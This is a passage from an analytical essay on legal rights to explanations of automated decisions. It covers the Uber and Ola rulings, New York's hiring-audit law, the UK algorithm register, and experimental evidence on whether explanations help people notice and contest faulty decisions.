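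Drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, brought the best-known cases about explaining automated decisions to workers. In March 2021 a district court in Amsterdam held that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay were automated decisions under Article 22, and ordered it to disclose the main criteria and how each affected the deductions. In April 2023 the appeal court ruled against Uber and, on the same day, ordered Ola to explain more, including how it used drivers' "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles".

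These victories were useful, because a driver who doesn't know about an earnings profile can't ask the company to correct it. But in October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not fully complied with the order concerning drivers it had dismissed, and owed €584,000 in penalties for the delay.

In August 2026 the regulator, the AP, fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, over events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists the legal grounds as Article 22, on solely automated decisions, and Article 13, on informing people about them.

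The fine therefore covered explanation, but only the general kind that Uber owed every driver in advance, not poor answers to individual drivers' questions. PPC Land notes that the AP did not divide the sum between the two grounds, so nobody can say how much of it was for the poor information, but an earlier fine gives a rough idea. In December 2023 the AP fined Uber €10 million for transparency failures, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) describes as including guidance notes available to drivers only in English. The difference suggests that the automated deactivations account for most of the larger fine.

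Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount of the fine. The French regulator, which worked with the AP on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet.

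How the case started matters more for explanations than the size of the fine, because it shows that requests for information can lead to enforcement even when the answers are poor. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, helped French drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work, which Sterling reports eventually led to the investigation. More than 170 drivers then complained through a human rights organisation in 2020. Enforcement took six years, though, and the fine doesn't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for them.

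### Publishing without being asked

A law can instead require organisations to publish information. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must tell candidates about the tool and publish a summary of the audit, which compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. For example, if a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women on to an interview, the women's *impact ratio* is 30/40, or 0.75. The summary is a very narrow system explanation, because it doesn't show how the tool chooses candidates, only how often it selects people from each group.

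In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so the other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

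The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department checked 32 companies and found one that had not complied, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. A system that relies on complaints was always likely to struggle, because a candidate who never gets a notice has no reason to think she should have had one.

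The United Kingdom keeps a public register of the algorithmic tools its government uses. The template for each record covers who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses, what part it plays in decisions and how officials deal with its risks. A completed record is close to a full system explanation. Registration became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but that November the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the change. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, and departments have added more since.

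The number of records doesn't show whether they cover the important tools. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal assessment of a machine-learning system that the welfare department used to select benefit claims for fraud checks. The assessment had found that the system wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. The public learned of this finding through a freedom of information request by campaigners, not from the register. A record of that system would have been much more useful to someone whose payment had stopped than thirty good records of tools that sort documents.

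### Understanding a system and spotting its mistakes

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 199 people different explanations of a university admissions algorithm. Some saw how the algorithm weighed each fact about an applicant, and some could change the facts and see how the result changed. Both features helped people answer questions about the algorithm correctly, and the interactive one helped more but took longer. Neither affected how much people trusted the algorithm's decisions.

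This is good evidence for letting people try made-up cases, as the hypothetical lender could do on its website. But the participants had nothing at stake, and being able to predict what an algorithm will do does not show that they can tell when it is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people predict its estimates and correct its mistakes, in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw a model's estimates of New York apartment prices and then made their own. The model was a simple weighted formula that used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and only some participants saw the weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact version were best at predicting the model's estimates. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people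 who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers thought the extra information had overloaded them. The difference disappeared in a later experiment that drew attention to what was odd about the apartment.

That result gives some reason to doubt that publishing a formula will expose bad decisions, but it doesn't transfer directly to a refused borrower, who knows her own circumstances better than the participants knew the apartment. If the lender gives her 144 points for income and she earns €42,000, she can see from the points table that she should have 168. She would be less likely to notice that the weight for debt is too low. The experiment applies better to the clerk, who sees hundreds of applications and knows each applicant only from the file.

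Explanations of a whole system and explanations of single decisions seem to reveal different faults. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked about 160 people to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Some read about the model as a whole, such as how much each factor counted. Others read about the individual case, for instance that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of another race. The explanations of individual cases were better at exposing unfair treatment of particular defendants. The study therefore supports giving people both kinds of explanation, although the participants were again outsiders, not defendants.

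*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested counterfactual explanations of decisions. The 127 participants saw a simple system decide whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Those who read counterfactuals became better at predicting the system's decisions than those who read no explanation, but no better than those who read ordinary causal explanations ("because he drank five units"). But they found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A company that chose its explanations by customer preference would pick the counterfactuals and might believe that its customers understood more.

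### More trust and fewer appeals

People can trust a system more after reading an explanation that contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 30 people, some of whom were given explanations with no real content. These explanations led to levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

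A misleading explanation may be worse than an empty one. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote readable summaries of it that mentioned neither. The summaries closely matched the model's decisions because they relied on other facts correlated with race and gender. Participants with legal training were far more willing to trust the model after reading them. A lender could publish a similarly misleading system explanation by accident if it chose the most readable summary that closely matched its model's decisions.

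The most direct comparison between the two kinds of explanation concerns courts. Researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The results, on seven-point scales, come from ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026:

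| | No explanation | System explanation | Decision explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 for both kinds together | |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 for both kinds together | |

The system explanation discouraged appeals almost as much as the decision explanation, though it contained nothing about the person's own case. Feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Being given an explanation apparently raised participants' trust much more than anything they learned from it.

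The release presents fewer appeals as a benefit to the courts. Whether it is a benefit depends on who stops appealing. Suppose the hypothetical lender refuses 1,500 people a year, 60 of them because it recorded the wrong income. It tries two versions of its page:

| | All appeals | Appeals by the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 150 | 6 |
| A page that reassures people | 100 | 4 |
| A page that shows people their recorded income | 100 | 45 |

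Both pages reduce appeals by a third. The first leaves two more people with a wrongful refusal, while the second helps 39 more wrongly refused people challenge the decision and saves everyone else some trouble. The average intention to appeal can't distinguish the two pages. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give some participants a faulty decision and see whether the explanation made those participants in particular more likely to object.

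Metikoš (2025) raises a concern in *A Procedural Sedative* that applies to the first page. He argues that explanations can placate people with information that doesn't help them contest anything, and that companies, which choose what to say, have a strong incentive to write them that way. He grants that people value a fair and open procedure even when it doesn't change the result. But researchers who study procedural justice also see a danger in this, since people who feel well treated are easier to exploit. The Dublin results fit his account, although they don't show that anyone who decided not to appeal had a good case.

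### Whether anyone gets a better result

There seems to be no experiment in which researchers gave people either a system explanation or a decision explanation for a real decision about them, then counted how many successfully challenged it. The nearest evidence comes from American credit, where people have been able to see their files for decades.

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on a study in which 1,001 people went through their credit reports with a trained helper. Of these, 262 found at least one error that might matter and disputed it. The credit agencies changed the reports of 206 of them, about four in five, and 129 people's credit scores changed. About 5% of all the participants ended up in a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan. The study had no comparison group, and people checking their reports alone would probably find fewer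 errors.

None of those people needed to know how the scoring formula worked, and nor would the applicant with two jobs.

Showing people a prediction can also change what they do. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student borrowers. Those who received messages saying they could look up their credit score paid late less often than the others, and their scores rose slightly. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores, which suggests why their behavior changed. This is much stronger evidence than an imagined court case, because the borrowers were managing their own debts and the researchers could see what they paid. It supports disclosing scores to people who are planning ahead, but it doesn't show that also describing the scoring system would help.

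The evidence for the four items is very uneven. Showing people their recorded personal data and scores has measurable benefits in real credit markets. Describing the algorithm improves understanding in laboratory studies, but results are mixed on whether it helps people spot mistakes. The benefit to affected people of summaries of training data and test failures has been argued but not yet shown.

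Research on explanation methods hasn't filled these gaps. In 2026, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber published a systematic review of work that tries to connect explainable AI with the law. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that they found most of this work fails to do so. The review takes its legal standard from *Dun & Bradstreet*. Measuring only how closely an explanation matches the model does not test whether anyone can understand or use it.

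Sovrano and colleagues, whose ranking put SHAP first, show how this happens. They deliberately considered methods for extracting information from a model but not ways of presenting it, because the law usually specifies content and a reasonable level of clarity and leaves presentation to the organisation. That limit was sensible for one paper, but if most researchers adopt it, companies will have well-tested techniques to choose from and little idea what to write in the letter. The review's verdict concerns research papers, and a company could still write an excellent letter without them, particularly if its model is a points table.

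### Whether to disclose more or rely on something else

Consumer groups conclude from the poor record that the duty to explain should be stronger. BEUC wants official guidelines to say that an explanation under Article 86 must enable people to recognise a breach of their rights, including a breach of the AI Act. The explanation would cover the system's purpose, the types of data and specific data used, and how these led to the outcome. It would also show whether anyone effectively supervised the system and whether the developer used biased data or failed to validate it. A consumer could use the explanation to complain to a regulator about a breach of the act under Article 85.

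BEUC's best argument is that a right to complain is of little use to someone who can't tell that anything went wrong. BEUC cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about the police in which the Court of Justice held that a person needs enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. BEUC also expects companies to build safer systems if they know they will have to describe them.

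The proposal's weakness is that it relies on companies to report their own violations. A lender may not know that its data are biased, and if it does, it is unlikely to say so in a letter to someone it has just refused. BEUC could answer that specific questions leave less room for evasion. The answer to "How many people in your data had recently arrived in the country?" is a number, and giving a false one is riskier than saying nothing about bias. A regulator who receives fifty complaints about the same lender can also compare the answers.

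*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because a legal explanation has to show causes and justify the result, while most modern machine learning finds statistical patterns and can do neither. Counterfactuals don't solve this problem, because a statement that €6,600 less debt would have changed the result doesn't show that the lender was entitled to refuse. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) gives an example of such a pattern, researchers' finding that owning a dog correlates with being a worse credit risk. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that her dog counted against her, but she still wouldn't know whether that was fair.

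An explanation can be useful even when it doesn't justify the decision. An applicant or journalist who learns that a lender counts dog ownership has an excellent reason to object, because the explanation shows that the decision can't be justified. The people who chose the inputs can also still give their reasons. *An Uninterpretable Right* partly accepts these points. It proposes a four-part test of whether an explanation is legally adequate, which requires justification as well as transparency, and it allows that explanations can help people audit a system.

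Dirutigliano and Baldini draw a more moderate conclusion from similar premises. They think access to information does little for people who lack the means to interpret it and act on it, but they would keep the right to explanation as one pillar of the rules and require explanations that people can use. Metikoš would also keep the right, but he complains that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation and not to an accurate one. After *Dun & Bradstreet* this overstates the law, but it is close to the truth in practice because people usually can't check what they are told. He would read Article 86 as requiring readable models where possible and as much access as possible for critical outsiders. The article's wording mentions neither requirement, and no court has interpreted it yet.

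Other sceptics prefer checks that don't depend on the affected person. Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that individual rights create a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time and expertise to use them. They were more hopeful about impact assessments, certification and building better systems. An auditor could find the lender's high error rate for young people without waiting for a complaint.

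New York City required audits, but outsiders could find hardly any. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the city's audits and concluded that the law had not defined clearly enough what it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. A stricter law could fix those problems. But even a perfect audit would not correct the income figure for the applicant with two jobs. The audit would include that case among the 3 in 100 statements misread, an error rate that would look quite good in a table.

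Auditors and regulators also need people to tell them where to look. According to European figures cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. PPC Land also cites an analysis finding that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. With so little enforcement, complaints from people who have received an odd explanation are an easy way to choose whom to inspect.

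Human review handles the two-jobs case much better than an audit does, and it doesn't require anyone to explain a model. The AP supports this approach, and in 2025 it proposed requiring reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when the case calls for it. But people are often poor at catching a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect.

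Explaining the result to the reviewer doesn't reliably help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. A reviewer who works through the applicant's evidence before seeing the score might do better. She would also do better if the applicant had told her what to look for, which the applicant can do only after seeing the income the lender recorded.

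The last alternative is liability, which would let people claim compensation for harm and leave companies to decide how to avoid it. Its advantage is that a company has to pay for bad decisions however well it explains them. But a claimant has to prove that the system was at fault, and the company holds the evidence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose such evidence about high-risk AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and includes a disclosure rule, for products sold after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wrongly refused loan.
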